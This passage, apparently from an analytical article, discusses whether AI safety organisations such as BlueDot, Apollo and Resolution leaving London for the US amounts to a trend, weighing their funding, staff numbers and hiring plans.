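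American organisations also have less reason to expand to London. The biggest donors, most of the frontier labs and the government with the most power over those labs are all in the United States, and a London organisation that grows will eventually want to be near at least one of them. METR and Redwood can work with AISI from Berkeley, as they already have, and would need a London office mainly to hire people who won't leave Britain.

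### A trend or a few well-funded exceptions

The three cases look like a trend because they happened in one year and the London group was small to begin with, but they have different causes. BlueDot seems to have moved because its work changed, Apollo opened an office while continuing to grow in London, and Irving went home with his partner. If Irving's partner had preferred to stay in Britain, Resolution might well have had its main office in London, and the apparent trend would consist only of BlueDot's relocation and Apollo's three-person office.

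All three had unusually large sums of money. BlueDot and Resolution have raised or secured more than $200 million between them, and Apollo turned down some of what investors offered. Most small safety organisations could not afford to open a second office in one of the most expensive cities in the world, or to move their staff there. The three may be exceptions, or others may also want to go, in which case more funding for the field would lead more of them to leave. It is hard to tell from outside which organisations are content to stay and which want to leave but can't afford to.

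Few people have left so far. BlueDot had about eight staff when it was preparing to move, and not all of them went. Apollo launched with eight people and has since added more than 25 in London and the rest of Europe. Even after BlueDot's departure and the losses from AISI's alignment team, London probably has more people working on AI safety than when the founders arrived, particularly if you count AISI and the labs.

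The change is clearer in where organisations plan to hire. Resolution could have up to 80 people in two years, most of them probably in Berkeley, and much of BlueDot's growth is likely to be in San Francisco. Those plans alone could add more jobs in the Bay Area than Apollo has in London. Such plans often slip, and Apollo's target of ten people in San Francisco by the end of 2026 will be an early test. BlueDot's next 30 hires will be a better test because it has offices and legal entities in both countries and enough money to hire in either.
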